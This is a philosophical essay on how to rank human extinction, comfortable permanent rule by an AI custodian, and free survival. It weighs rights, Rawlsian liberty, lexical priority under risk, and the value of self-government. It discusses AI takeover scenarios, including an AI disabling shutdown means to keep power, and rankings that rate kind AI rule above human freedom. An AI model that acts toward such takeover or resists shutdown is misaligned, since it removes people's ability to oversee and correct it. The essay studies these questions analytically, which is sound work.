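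Lippert-Rasmussen's objection has more force when the alternative is extinction. By refusing to install a custodian, the laboratory preserves the status of 8 billion people for the short time until the rival system kills them. Someone who values human status might reasonably think those people have a stronger claim to be rescued.

### What a pure constraint leaves unchanged

A pure side constraint restricts what agents may do but does not change how outcomes rank. If the right to be free is such a constraint, it makes it wrong to impose custody on free people. But if outcomes are ranked by comfort alone, custody (90) still ranks above free survival (70) and extinction (0), by the same margins as if nobody had that right.

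This combination is consistent. Many people think it wrong to kill a healthy man for his organs even if doing so would save five patients, and they can still agree that five survivors are better than one. With custody, though, the gap between what people may do and what they should hope for is uncomfortable. Someone who accepts the constraint and ranks outcomes by comfort should refuse to install a custodian but hope that somebody else does. If an AI takes over against everyone's wishes and governs kindly, she should think the takeover seriously wrong and still be glad it happened.

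A person who rejects that attitude needs a reason to rank custody lower. The constraint does not give her one, but she can combine the constraint with any of the other ways of counting freedom.

### Whom the constraint binds

If an AI can act on moral limits, the constraint forbids it to take unchecked power over people. An AI that already has this power must not act to keep it, for example by disabling the means of shutting it down or blocking attempts to build a check. It must accept checks even if it treats people well. But an AI might be so much more capable than humans that no check would work, even with its cooperation. It would then dominate people without doing anything further, and under a rule about actions, only the steps it took to gain its position could be wrong.

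A rule against dominating people would not apply to a laboratory that built and installed an AI custodian and then became subject to it like everyone else, because the AI would hold the power. To cover the laboratory, the constraint must also forbid subjecting people to domination by another. A trader who sells a captive wrongs him in this way, even though the buyer becomes his master.

Consent could affect whether AI rule wrongs the people under it. LibreTexts notes that Nozick would allow adults to enter slavery voluntarily, so on his view a person can waive the right not to have a master. If all 8 billion people alive agreed to an AI custodian, its builders would not violate their rights. But custody is permanent, and nobody can waive the rights of people born later. After ten generations of that size, the original agreement would cover only 8 billion of the 80 billion people who had lived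 under the AI.

Most AI builders risk losing control of their systems but do not intend to install a master, and side constraints are hard to apply to risks. Nozick asked how small the probability of a violation must be before imposing it no longer violates anyone's rights. A rule against every such risk would forbid driving, but a limit of 1 per cent per laboratory would let ten laboratories each run an independent risk of 0.9 per cent, and the chance that at least one lost control would be nearly 9 per cent.

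Now suppose people face a choice between two risky programmes. One has a 5 per cent chance of extinction, the other has a 20 per cent chance of custody, and each otherwise leads to free survival. With a limit of 1 per cent, the constraint forbids both and does not rank them, so people must avoid both if they can. Expected comfort is 532 billion per generation for the programme that risks extinction and 592 billion for the one that risks custody, which is more than the 560 billion of certain free survival.

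The comfort ranking causes more trouble when risks fall within the limit. On that ranking, a programme with a 0.9 per cent chance of custody is worth about 561.4 billion, slightly more than one with no risk. The constraint permits both, so people who otherwise rank by comfort should choose the riskier programme because it might put them under a master. This seems a serious objection to combining a pure constraint with a ranking by comfort, since many decisions about AI involve risks that somebody considers small enough to accept.

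A pure constraint allows governments and other bystanders to stop a laboratory by permissible means, but does not require them to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* describes respect for individual rights as Nozick's key standard for judging what states do, so a government may not install a custodian either. But a government that stands by while a company installs one breaks no side constraint unless it also has a duty to protect people. A call to halt research, such as Sparrow's, can therefore rest on the constraint when he addresses researchers, but needs a further duty when he addresses the governments that could stop them.

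### Exceptions for catastrophe

Nozick says in a footnote that he hopes largely to avoid the question of whether constraints hold even when breaking them would avert "catastrophic moral horror". The question is unavoidable when human extinction is at stake, because an absolute constraint forbids the laboratory to install a custodian even if everyone would otherwise die. Moderate deontologists hold that a large enough benefit can justify breaking a constraint. Brink (2023) describes them as treating rights as contributory and defeasible, so that a right counts towards the verdict on an act but other considerations can defeat it. Bruns's (2021) doctoral thesis on constraints also distinguishes absolute from moderate versions.

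A moderate view needs a threshold, and the choice of unit matters. Suppose an agent may impose custody if this produces at least 720 billion points of comfort, the amount at stake in saving one generation from extinction. The laboratory may then save humanity. But imposing custody on people who would otherwise be free produces an extra 160 billion points per generation, or 800 billion over five generations. The same threshold would therefore permit anyone to subjugate free people to make them more comfortable, if the arrangement lasted that long.

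Measuring the benefit per dominated life avoids this result. Custody gives each person 90 points more than extinction and 20 points more than free survival, however many generations it lasts. If an agent may impose domination only if it benefits each person by at least, say, 50 points, she may impose it to prevent extinction but not to increase comfort. Any threshold above 20 and up to 90 has the same effect.

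This is nearly the same range as the deductions from well-being that place custody between free survival and extinction, because both methods weigh domination against the same amounts of comfort. But they give different results for custody that no human chose to impose. With a deduction of 50, each life in that world is worth 40, and free survival would have been much better. With a threshold of 50 and no deduction, the AI has acted wrongly, but custody is still the best outcome.

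### Counting violations within outcomes

Amartya Sen's "Rights and Agency" (1982) lets rights affect the ranking itself. In one example, a gang plans to beat up a shopkeeper called Ali, and his friend Donna can find out where to warn him only by breaking into another man's room. A strict constraint would forbid the break-in, however badly the gang would hurt Ali. Sen proposes a "goal rights system", in which the fulfilment and violation of rights are among the things that make a state of affairs better or worse. Donna may then break in, because the beating would be a worse violation than the intrusion.

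In the numerical example, extinction also violates rights, since the AI kills 8 billion people. Custody violates the rights of 8 billion people in every generation. Suppose that only violations matter and that one killing counts as much as ten dominated lives. Extinction then counts as much as 80 billion dominated lives, and this total never grows because nobody remains for the AI to wrong. Custody adds 8 billion per generation, so it is as bad as extinction after ten generations and worse from the eleventh onwards.

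A weight larger than ten would only delay this result, which many people would find absurd. If one killing counts as much as a thousand dominated lives, custody becomes worse from the 1,001st generation. Because custody is permanent, it eventually becomes worse than extinction under any finite weight. Only a rule that no number of dominated lives is as bad as one killing would prevent this, and that rule would favour dominating all of humanity forever over permitting a single murder.

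The problem also affects futures that nobody would call custody. Suppose that in free survival humans dominate just 1 per cent of each generation, or 80 million people. The totals, in billions of dominated lives or their equivalent, are then as follows:

| Generations | Extinction | Custody | Free survival with 1 per cent dominated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 8 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 80 | 80 | 0.8 |
| 11 | 80 | 88 | 0.88 |
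| 1,000 | 80 | 8,000 | 80 |
| 1,001 | 80 | 8,008 | 80.08 |

If futures are ranked only by a weighted count of violations, then from the 1,001st generation, a future in which 99 per cent of people have no master ranks as worse than one in which an AI killed everybody at the start. No plausible change to the weights fixes this. The fault lies in using the count as the whole ranking, because it includes every wrong in a long future and nothing good about it.

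In *A Coherent Goals-Rights System in the Light of Political Liberalism*, Gotoh describes Sen's proposal as a system of several values that balances rights against social goals and against one another. She distinguishes rights to civil freedom, well-being freedom and political freedom. Custody might secure well-being freedom better than any existing society, by making sure that everyone has food, health care and whatever else they need to do basic things. It gives people no effective political freedom, because even if they all voted on equal terms, they could not remove the AI. They have civil freedom only while the AI allows it. In extinction nobody enjoys any of the three, so a ranking that includes fulfilled rights gives a reason to favor custody that a count of violations leaves out.

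Suppose we count comfort along with the violations, subtracting 30 points for each dominated life and 300 for each killing. Extinction then has a one-time value of −2,400 billion, while custody gains 480 billion in every generation and so never becomes the worse outcome. As with a deduction from well-being, custody can become worse only if domination subtracts more than the 90 points that comfort adds to each life. If domination subtracts 100 points and each killing 1,000, custody loses 80 billion per generation and reaches extinction's value of −8,000 billion after 100 generations.

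Not everyone accepts that rights belong in such calculations. Sugden (1993), in *Rights*, considers Sen's complaint that procedural theories are inflexible because they don't allow one rights violation to be traded against another. These theories treat rights as rules about who may decide what. Sugden argues that there are good reasons not to allow such trades if rights matter on contractarian grounds, that is, as terms that people could agree to live by. Someone who takes this view can reject the calculation for extinction and custody from the start, but then can't use rights to judge which of the two is worse.

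### Rankings that differ from one agent to another

Sen also considers whether the value of an outcome might depend on who is evaluating it. An AI's builder could rank a world in which she has subjected people to it below an otherwise identical world in which somebody else has. Each agent would still aim at the best outcome, but by her own ranking. The theory could therefore forbid her to commit one violation even to prevent several by others.

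Suppose the builder deducts 30 points per life from any custody that she imposes herself. She then values it at 60, below free survival at 70, so she should not impose it on free people. For her, C − E is 480 billion per generation and F − C is 80 billion. An onlooker who imposes nothing makes no deduction, so his figures are 720 billion and −160 billion. How much better custody is than extinction therefore depends on which of them is evaluating it.

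Regan (1983), in *Against Evaluator Relativity*, considers a theory on which every father should favour his own child. Jones can help either his own child or Smith's, and he asks Smith what to do. The theory requires Jones to help his own child, but it requires Smith to recommend helping Smith's child. Similarly, if the builder asks the onlooker whether to switch on a custodian, the onlooker should urge her to do it because that leads to the best outcome by his ranking, even though he knows she would be acting wrongly.

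The theory could add a duty to give sincere advice, but Regan replies that the difficulty extends to every way one person influences another. The onlooker would also have reason to fund the builder's project or remove obstacles from her path. Regan also mentions having the onlooker value the builder's acting rightly, but dismisses this as too gimmicky. The conflict disappears if the onlooker instead deducts the same 30 points whoever imposes custody. But the ranking is then no longer relative to the agent, and it again permits the builder to dominate some people to prevent others from dominating more.

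Agents with different rankings can also defeat their own aims. Suppose two laboratories each have a 20 per cent chance of losing control to a custodial AI, and each has a safety team that could reduce its own laboratory's risk by 5 percentage points or the other's by 10. If each cares especially about not being the one to subject humanity to AI rule, each will use its team to reduce its own risk, leaving both with a risk of 15 per cent. If they had exchanged teams, both would have had a risk of 10 per cent. Regan describes the same structure with fathers who could each do more for the other's child, and argues that it cannot arise when everyone shares the same ranking.

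Regan's deeper objection is that these rankings do not explain why an act is right. Sen compares moral evaluation to judging the beauty of Mount Everest, which may be beautiful from five miles south but not from five miles east. Regan accepts that both judgements can be true, because the mountain looks different from the two places. But even if outcomes could be good from one position and bad from another, the builder would need a reason to act on the view from her position rather than the onlooker's. If her reason is that the theory requires it, the goodness of the outcome does not explain why her act is right. Regan admits that this argument is weaker than those he gives against other readings of Sen, and a defender could reply that people need no special reason to act on the view from their own position.

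People who accept side constraints have their own reason to reject the translation. Regan, crediting the philosopher Derek Parfit, observes that parents who favour their own children think they are entitled to do so, and seldom believe that a benefit to their child is a greater good than the same benefit to a neighbour's child. Similarly, a builder may refuse to install a custodian because she thinks the decision is not hers to make, without believing that her being the one to install it would make the world worse.

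## Freedom from domination ranked above all comfort

A builder can refuse to install a custodian and still rank custody first because it is comfortable. If she thinks no amount of comfort could make custody as good as free survival, she needs a different ranking. A fixed deduction for domination could produce that ranking only by making some comfortable lives count as worse than no life at all. Giving freedom lexical priority over comfort avoids this problem because it sets no rate at which comfort can make up for lost freedom.

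Lexical priority is named after lexicographical order, the order of words in a dictionary. "Azure" comes before "baby" because A comes before B, even though "baby" has the earlier second letter. Second letters matter only when the first letters are the same. Someone who gives freedom lexical priority over comfort compares outcomes by their freedom first, and considers comfort only if they are equally free. If free survival contains more freedom than custody, it still ranks higher when custody's comfort score rises from 90 to 10,000.

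### Rawls's priority of liberty

The best-known ranking of this kind comes from the political philosopher John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he asks which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know what place they would have in it. He argues that they would choose one principle that gives everyone the same basic liberties and another that limits social and economic inequality. Taylor's *The Priority of Liberty* quotes the rule that puts liberty first: "the basic liberties can be restricted only for the sake of liberty". According to the Pomona College course handout *Rawls on liberty* (2006), Rawls allows everyone's liberty to be reduced only if this strengthens the whole system of liberty they share, and he allows some people less liberty than others only if those with less find the arrangement acceptable.

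Rawls (1981), in *The Basic Liberties and Their Priority*, says the rule forbids a government to take political liberties from a group on the grounds that its members might block policies the economy needs. The rule holds even if the people who lose the liberties are the same people who gain from the loss. On this view, the extra 20 points of comfort would not justify custody, even though the people under the AI enjoy that comfort themselves.

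The rule protects only the liberties Rawls lists: freedom of thought and conscience, the political liberties, freedom of association, the liberty and integrity of the person, and the protections of the rule of law. Freedom from domination is not on the list, though people in custody would have no effective political liberties and could not count on keeping the others.

Rawls also limits the rule to "reasonably favorable conditions", in which people could establish and exercise the basic liberties if they had the political will. These conditions depend on a society's culture, its skill in running institutions and its wealth, though great wealth isn't required. Where they are missing, *A Theory of Justice* permits limits on liberty if they are needed to bring about a society in which everyone can enjoy it. That might excuse a temporary AI custodian that prepared people to govern themselves,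 but not a permanent one.

It is unclear whether conditions in custody are favourable in this sense. If the AI is a natural obstacle, like a harsh climate, no amount of human will could establish secure liberties, and the priority does not apply. If the AI is more like a dictator, its refusal to give up power is a failure of political will, so the priority still applies and the AI's rule violates it.

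Neither interpretation supports preferring extinction. Rawls's rule ranks ways of arranging a society, and there would be no society after extinction. Nor could anyone defend extinction as a restriction of liberty for the sake of liberty, since nobody would gain any. Rawls gives the basic liberties priority because people need them to develop and exercise two moral powers, a sense of justice and a capacity to form and pursue a view of what is good. This reason even favours custody, since people in custody could still develop and exercise these powers to some extent, especially if the custodian left speech and religion alone.

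Critics also doubt that Rawls's arguments support such a strict rule. *The Priority of Liberty: Political not Kantian* reports and disputes a 2003 objection by Taylor, who accused Rawls of inferring lexical priority from the high priority of the interests that the liberties serve. Someone who subtracts 80 points for domination also gives freedom high priority, but enough comfort under a custodian could still outweigh those points. A defender of lexical priority needs a further argument to show that no amount of comfort would be enough.

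### Two rules that put freedom first

"Freedom comes first" can mean aiming first for as many free lives as possible, or for as few dominated lives as possible after the takeover. The two aims always give the same ranking of futures with the same number of people, but they rank extinction differently.

| Outcome | Free lives per generation | Dominated lives per generation | Total comfort per generation |
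|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction (E) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Custody (C) | 0 | 8 billion | 720 billion |
| Free survival (F) | 8 billion | 0 | 560 billion |

If the aim is as many free lives as possible, free survival ranks first. Extinction and custody tie on that measure because neither contains any free lives, so comfort decides between them, and custody ranks second and extinction last.

A rule that first minimises the number of dominated lives, and then maximises comfort, ranks free survival first, extinction second and custody last. Neither free survival nor extinction contains any dominated lives, so comfort decides between them. Custody contains 8 billion dominated lives per generation. The rule counts only domination after the takeover, so it leaves out the killings that a count of rights violations would include. Lovett and Whitfield's principle of minimising domination, which they state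 for institutions, would give the same order if it had strict priority over comfort.

The slogan that freedom comes first therefore does not determine which rule to use. A person who accepts it might prefer either human extinction or life under a kind master, depending on whether she thinks domination is bad in itself or only the absence of something good.

Under both rules, each gap between outcomes is a pair of numbers, with freedom compared first, because no amount of comfort equals a free life. Under the rule that counts free lives, the gap between custody and extinction (C − E) is no free lives and 720 billion points of comfort per generation, while the gap between free survival and custody (F − C) is 8 billion free lives and −160 billion points. F − C is therefore the larger gap, whatever the comfort scores.

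This supports Redwood Research's suggestion that people should act in almost the same way whether a takeover has a 10 or a 90 per cent chance of causing extinction. Neither takeover leaves anyone free. The lower chance of extinction is better, but only as a tie-breaker, so even a tiny increase in the chance of avoiding the takeover matters more. Someone who wants as few dominated lives as possible, however, should prefer the takeover with the 90 per cent chance of extinction, since it leads to an expected 0.8 billion dominated lives per generation instead of 7.2 billion.

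Rawls saw that a lexical order works only if people can fully satisfy the first principle, because otherwise they never get to the second. A society can give everyone the basic liberties and then turn to prosperity, but a rule that puts the number of free lives first can never be fully satisfied, because there could always be more. It would rank a future with 8.1 billion free people per generation and a comfort score of 5 above one with 8 billion free people and a score of 70. Using the proportion of people who are free would avoid this, but the rule could no longer rank extinction, because there would be no people to calculate a proportion from.

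### Small risks of domination

A lexical rule also needs some way to handle choices whose outcomes are uncertain.

Giving freedom infinite value does not work. Martin Smith, in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, describes a doctor choosing between three medicines that all cure a fatal disease but have a 20 per cent, 1 per cent and one in 100 million chance of killing the patient. If a death is infinitely bad, even the smallest of these chances is infinitely bad in expectation, so all three medicines come out equally bad. Smith, building on work by Chad Lee-Stronach, suggests keeping separate scales for different values. For freedom and comfort, that means comparing the expected number of free lives first and expected comfort only if there is a tie.

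This version distinguishes between the risks, but it makes comfort almost irrelevant. Suppose people can either give up advanced AI and live freely with a comfort score of 30, or develop it and live freely with a score of 70, but with a one-in-a-billion risk of custody. Giving it up leads to 8 billion free lives per generation, compared with an expected 7,999,999,992 if they develop it. Under this rule, people should give it up and lose 320 billion points of comfort per generation so that, on average, eight more people are free.

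The free-lives rule has a worse consequence for people already in custody. Suppose they could start a revolt that had a one-in-a-million chance of restoring freedom and would otherwise provoke the AI into killing everyone. Nobody will ever be free unless they revolt, and revolting raises the expected number of free lives to 8,000 per generation, so under the rule they should revolt. Someone who adopted the rule because it ranks custody above extinction would then have to accept near-certain extinction for a tiny chance of freedom.

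In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) argues that every way of applying lexical priority to risk is unsatisfactory. If any chance of affecting the higher value takes priority, the lower value hardly ever counts, since almost every act has some chance of affecting almost anything. If only certainty counts, the priority hardly ever applies, because people are almost never certain. The remaining option is to give a risk priority over comfort only when it exceeds some limit, so that smaller risks can be worth taking.

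Jackson and Smith (2006) raise a difficulty for such limits in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*. They imagine a skier who is about to cause an avalanche that will kill ten people. A bystander can save them only by shooting him, and she does not know whether he is doing it on purpose. She accepts an absolute rule against killing the innocent but applies it only if the chance of innocence is at least 5 per cent. Suppose there are two such skiers on different slopes, each with a 4 per cent chance of being innocent. She may shoot either of them, whatever she does about the other. But the chance that at least one is innocent is nearly 8 per cent, so the rule forbids her to shoot both.

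Huemer finds the same problem in rankings of good things. In the case of freedom, suppose that reducing the chance of custody by at least 1 percentage point is worth any loss of comfort, but a smaller reduction is not worth a great loss. Two safety projects would each reduce the chance by 0.6 points, and each would greatly reduce comfort. Neither project is worth the loss on its own, but the two together are, so whether people should fund them depends on whether someone describes them as one decision or two.

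One reply is to apply the limit to the combined risk of everything people do over time. Huemer answers that even a court system that was extremely careful in each case would exceed such a limit after millions of trials. The problem is worse if the future has no end. If AI research adds a 0.001 per cent chance of custody each year, the total exceeds 1 per cent after about 1,005 years, and from then on no benefit could justify another year of research.

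Another reply limits the risk to each person instead of the risk that someone suffers. This helps with courts, which will almost certainly punish somebody unjustly but put each individual at little risk. It does not help with custody, because an AI that takes over dominates everyone at once, so each person's risk is the same as humanity's. Huemer also objects that a limit of 10 per cent per person would favour destroying one of ten cities at random over taking a 10.1 per cent risk of killing one innocent person.

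Many defenders of absolute rules recommend ignoring very small chances. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, notes that this solves several stubborn problems. It would allow people to develop AI at a one-in-a-billion risk of custody and rule out a revolt with a one-in-a-million chance of success. But a revolt with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success would still kill everyone 99.9 per cent of the time. To reject that revolt too, people would have to ignore chances as large as one in a thousand, and then they should also ignore a one-in-a-thousand chance of custody when deciding whether to build an AI. A lexical rule needs to give small risks of losing freedom much more weight than small chances of regaining it, which a single cut-off cannot do.

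Smith's own solution is to ignore outcomes that would be abnormal, whatever their probability. A lottery win is improbable but not abnormal, because some ticket has to win. Smith's solution could justify ignoring the chance that a well-understood machine enslaves its owners. But if developers do not understand why their AI systems behave as they do, losing control of one might not be abnormal, so the solution would not justify ignoring the chance of an AI takeover.

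Huemer prefers to give up lexical priority and assign every reason a finite weight. A 10 per cent chance of domination then has a tenth of the weight of certain domination. For custody, domination would again count as a deduction from comfort, which brings back the problems that lexical priority was supposed to solve.

### A ceiling on the value of comfort

Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019), in *Axiological absolutism and risk*, argue that people can keep absolute priorities and still use ordinary expected value. They cap the total value of the lesser good, so the higher good can outrank any amount of it without having infinite value. Lee-Stronach (2018), in *Morality Under Risk*, gives an example with two charities. Saving a life is worth 10 units. Each further headache cured adds less value than the last, and the total approaches 10 but never reaches it. A donor who is certain to save a life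 should do so, however many headaches she could cure instead. But if the life-saving charity has only a 1 per cent chance of success, its expected value is 0.1. Curing many headaches for certain might be worth 5, so she should cure the headaches.

The same method can rank freedom above comfort. If freedom adds 100 to the value of a life and a comfort score of c adds 100c/(c + 30), the amount added by comfort approaches 100 as c increases but never reaches it.

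| Outcome | Comfort score | Value of comfort | Value of freedom | Value of a life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction (E) | – | – | – | 0 |
| Custody (C) | 90 | 75 | 0 | 75 |
| Free survival (F) | 70 | 70 | 100 | 170 |

Custody is still far better than extinction, since C − E is now 600 billion per generation. F − C is 760 billion. Raising custody's comfort score to 10,000 would make each life in custody worth 99.7, still less than a free life with no comfort.

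The ceiling also removes the extreme results about risk. Free people with a comfort score of 30 have lives worth 150. If developing AI would raise the score to 70 and the value of a life to 170, it is worth doing as long as the risk of custody is below about 21 per cent. A revolt that would cause extinction if it failed is worth starting only if its chance of success is above 44 per cent.

A 21 per cent risk of permanent subjection will seem far too high to most people who think freedom comes first. They could value freedom at 1,000 instead of 100, which reduces the acceptable risk to about 2 per cent. But people in custody should then revolt if their chance of success is just over 7 per cent, even though failure means extinction. Valuing freedom more highly makes people more cautious about losing it but also more reckless in trying to regain it, because both depend on how much better free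 survival is than custody.

The ceiling also applies only within each life, so a large number of comfortable people can still outweigh a smaller number of free ones. Eight billion lives in custody are worth 600 billion, while 3 billion free lives are worth 510 billion. To prevent this, the ceiling must apply to everyone's combined comfort. Smith objects that this counts some people's well-being for more than others'. If the first person's headache counts as 1, the second person's must count as perhaps a half and the third person's as a quarter. The comfort of the eight-billionth person in custody would count for almost nothing, although she enjoys it as much as anyone else.

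Barrington argues that, given modest assumptions, rankings of this sort conflict with the principle that a comparison between two outcomes should not depend on people whose existence and welfare are the same in both. For example, if the value of total comfort had a ceiling, the value of curing a disease today would depend on how comfortable people were in ancient Egypt.

Lee-Stronach discusses the related problem of where to start counting. Suppose a life's comfort score rises from 0 to 90 in three steps of 30. If the ceiling applies to the whole rise, the rise is worth 75. If people value each step as though it started from zero, each is worth 50 and the total is 150, which is more than freedom is worth. A custodian could then make comfort outweigh freedom by providing it in stages. Lee-Stronach tentatively proposes counting benefits together when they compete, over time, with the same people's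 more important claims. Everyone in custody has a continuing claim to be free, so on this view all the comfort they receive would count towards one ceiling.

### From trivial to total subjection

Lexical priority has a problem even without risk, because domination comes in degrees. If the choices in a person's life were divided into 100 equal parts, the AI would have unchecked power over none of them in free survival and all of them in custody. Between these two worlds are 99 worlds of partial custody, and in each the AI has unchecked power over one more part than in the last.

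Someone who gives every bit of freedom lexical priority must refuse to give an AI even a first small piece of unchecked power, whatever it offers in return. She has to turn down a cure for cancer if getting it means giving the AI unchecked control of the traffic lights. Most people would accept that trade, and might go on accepting further trades if the AI offered enough each time.

Suppose that 2 extra points of comfort make up for subjecting each further hundredth of a person's choices. A hundred such steps lead from free survival, with a comfort score of 70, to total subjection, with a score of 270. If each world is at least as good as the one before it, the last is at least as good as the first. Even if the comfort required doubled at each step, the total would be finite, and lexical priority implies that no finite amount is enough. Anyone who thinks comfort can never make up for total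 subjection must therefore either reject at least one step however much comfort it adds, although it changes only one-hundredth of a person's choices, or deny that "at least as good as" carries over from step to step.

Gustaf Arrhenius and Wlodek Rabinowicz examine how sharp such a break has to be in "Value Superiority" (2015). They distinguish two senses in which one kind of good can be superior to another. In the stronger sense, any amount of the better good outranks any amount of the other. In the weaker sense, only some large enough amount of the better good has to outrank any amount of the other. They show that a series of small steps can lead from one good to another that is inferior in the stronger sense, even if no single step leads to a good that is inferior in that sense to the one before it. But at least one step must lead to a good that is inferior in the weaker sense to the one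 before it.

Diminishing value explains how the weaker kind of break can occur between very similar goods. Suppose each additional life in which a person controls 60 parts adds less value than the last, and the total approaches 100. Lives with 59 parts follow the same pattern, but their total approaches 99. Once there are enough of the freer lives for their total value to exceed 99, no number of the others can match them. Yet two lives with 59 parts might easily be worth more than one with 60. The break appears only when the numbers are large, and it does not mean that losing control of one part ruins a person's life.

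This suggests a weaker view, on which having enough freedom outranks comfort but having more than enough does not. For example, people might need to control at least 60 of the 100 parts. Above that line they could trade freedom for comfort, so the cure for cancer no longer poses a problem, and a world with 80 free parts and a comfort score of 90 might be better than free survival with a score of 70. But no amount of comfort would make up for falling below the line. If the first aim is to have as many people as possible above the line, free survival still ranks first. Custody and extinction still tie on that aim, since neither leaves anyone above the line, and custody ranks second because it offers more comfort.

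Rawls gives some guidance on where to draw the line by distinguishing between regulating a liberty and restricting it. Rules of order in a debate regulate speech, because not everyone can speak at once, while a ban on arguing for a political doctrine restricts it. The priority he gives liberty protects the "central range of application" of each basic liberty, and he warns that a longer list of basic liberties would weaken the protection of the most important ones. A line based on this distinction would treat control of elections or the press very differently from control of traffic lights, so it would not count all hundred parts equally.

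Such a line will still have unclear cases close to it. Lee-Stronach considers a parallel series that runs from mild headaches through migraines to death, and suggests that it may be indeterminate whether two neighbouring harms differ enough for one to take priority. A defender of freedom could similarly say that no exact number of parts marks the line. Lee-Stronach notes that the theory then gives less guidance about similar options. That hardly matters for the three outcomes in the example, since free survival and custody are at opposite ends of the series. It matters much more for people who hand over power gradually, because each new system may take only a little more control and bring benefits that seem worth it. If they cannot say exactly where the line is, they have to stop handing over power well before they reach it.

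## Self-government as valuable in itself

People who hand over power a little at a time might find that every step improves their lives and still think the world has lost something good. They may think it is good for people to run their own affairs, even when someone else would run them better. They can hold this view without believing that anyone has wronged them or that freedom outranks all comfort. On this view, agency is valuable for its own sake, where agency is the power of people, individually or together, to set their own ends and shape what happens to them.

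Self-government could be valuable in itself even if it made no one's life go better, unlike autonomy counted as part of well-being. Some people think justice, or the survival of a rare species, is valuable in this way.

### Agency and well-being

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen drew the distinction in his Dewey Lectures, *Well-Being, Agency and Freedom*, published in 1985. He describes well-being and agency as two perspectives on a person, "neither of which can subsume the other". Well-being concerns how well or badly her life goes, and agency concerns her aims and how she acts on them. A nurse who stays in a besieged city may achieve exactly what she set out to do while hunger and danger make her own life worse in almost every respect. An account of either her well-being or her achievement alone would leave out the other.

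Sen later combined this distinction with another, between what a person achieves and what she is free to achieve. Frontline's *Capabilities, freedom and human development*, a magazine article on his work, describes the four resulting categories and notes that a person's agency goals can include things other than her own well-being. People in custody achieve a great deal of well-being and are free to achieve it for as long as the AI allows. They can also pursue some goals beyond their own well-being, such as restoring a wetland or caring for a neighbour. But they cannot pursue the goal of a humanity without a master, however much they care about it.

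A helpful AI ruler could still fulfill most of people's other goals. In *Inequality Reexamined* (1992), Sen distinguishes between a person's aims being fulfilled and her achieving them herself. If people want malaria and war to end and the AI ends both, their aims are fulfilled, but by the AI. AI rule could fulfill more of people's aims than any society has. Someone who values self-government must therefore value people achieving their aims themselves, since the fulfillment of those aims alone would be a reason to welcome a sufficiently helpful master.

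Distinguishing agency from well-being does not establish that agency has final value, since agency could still be valuable only as a means. But the distinction does answer one criticism of Sen. Pettit (2001) reports the philosopher G. A. Cohen's charge that Sen has an "athletic" image of people, as though they could fare well only through their own choice and effort, and that this "overestimates the place of freedom and activity in well-being". A vaccine benefits a baby who had no say in getting it, and an AI's medicine would benefit people in custody in the same way. A person who values agency separately from well-being can accept this and leave custody's comfort score at 90.

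### Freedom apart from any particular choice

Suppose a government bans a book that nobody wants to read. The freedom to read it was useless, but people may still think they have lost something because they are now less free. The political philosopher Ian Carter defends a general version of this thought in *The independent value of freedom* (2007, first published in 1995). *The importance of liberty is not in its value* quotes him as saying that freedom has value "independently of the value of the actions one is free to do", and independently of any other consequence.

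The reference to consequences is needed because something can be valuable apart from any particular use and still be only a means. Money is useful to people who have not decided what to buy, but only because they will eventually buy something. Freedom could be like money, since people do not know which options they will need later. In that case, it would be worth little under a reliable AI custodian that met their needs as they arose. But if freedom has value apart from all its consequences, people lose that value under even the most reliable custodian.

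*The importance of liberty is not in its value* rejects Carter's thesis. It argues that some actions must be free to have value, but that freedom adds no value of its own. Generosity may work this way. Giving money freely is generous and handing over the same sum at gunpoint is not, so generosity requires freedom. But a free person who gives nothing has not been generous.

The two accounts differ about free people who have nothing worthwhile to do. If settlers on a barren planet could choose only between equally pointless activities, their freedom would have some value on Carter's account and none on the other. The accounts need not differ about custody. Perhaps people can write their own constitution, or decide together what humanity should attempt next, only if nobody can overrule them. If those activities are worth 30 points per life, free survival gains 30 points even if freedom itself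 is worth nothing. That gain depends on people using their freedom well.

Using Carter against custody faces a greater difficulty, because by freedom he means how much a person can do, not freedom from domination. He thinks a master reduces this freedom only to the extent that the master is likely to interfere. An AI that rarely interfered and built remarkable machines for people to use might leave them with more of it than anyone has now. Carter shows how freedom could be valuable apart from particular choices, but the case for ranking free survival above custody requires that self-government, rather than the number of things a person can do, have this kind of value.

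### Permanent disempowerment as a catastrophe

Researchers who study AI risk usually ask whether the loss of agency would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, sets out a six-premise argument. The first five premises together imply that AI systems beyond human control will permanently disempower nearly all humans by 2070. The sixth is that this would be an existential catastrophe, which he defines, loosely following the philosopher Toby Ord, as an event that drastically reduces the value of the paths civilisation could realistically take.

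Carlsmith gives the sixth premise a probability of 95 per cent, assuming the other five are true, and adds, "I haven't thought about this one very much". Multiplying all six of his probabilities gives about 5 per cent, although he later raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. Someone who accepted his first five figures but gave the last premise only 50 per cent would get about 2.7 per cent. Revising only their view of the value of life without power would therefore nearly halve their estimate of the risk of catastrophe, even if they still expected AI systems to behave the same way.

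His main reason is the effect on the future. If AI systems took control while pursuing goals their designers never intended, he thinks the result would very likely fall far short of what civilisation could otherwise have achieved. His doubts are also about how good that future would be. Intelligent systems might converge on similar goals, though he thinks the "intrinsic rightness" of those goals is a bad reason to expect this, and he finds reasons based on cooperation harder to assess. The AI systems in power might also be conscious and enjoy their existence, or share some human aims.

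Most of this reasoning does not apply to the comparison between custody and free survival, because both contain the same number of people and the people in custody are comfortable by stipulation. The 95 per cent figure covers every way in which humans could lose power against their will, and many of those would be much worse than comfortable custody. It is therefore not an estimate of how likely comfortable custody is to be a catastrophe.

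Carlsmith comes closer to the value of agency when he explains why he restricts the premise to unintentional disempowerment. Sharing power with AI systems might turn out to be right, he writes, but people should choose that path on purpose and with full knowledge. He wants people to keep control until they understand what is at stake and can choose wisely, though he denies that humans have a deep right to power over the systems they build. On this view, self-government is a means to wise choices. If it is valuable in itself, people have a reason to choose their own future even when an AI would choose more wisely for them.

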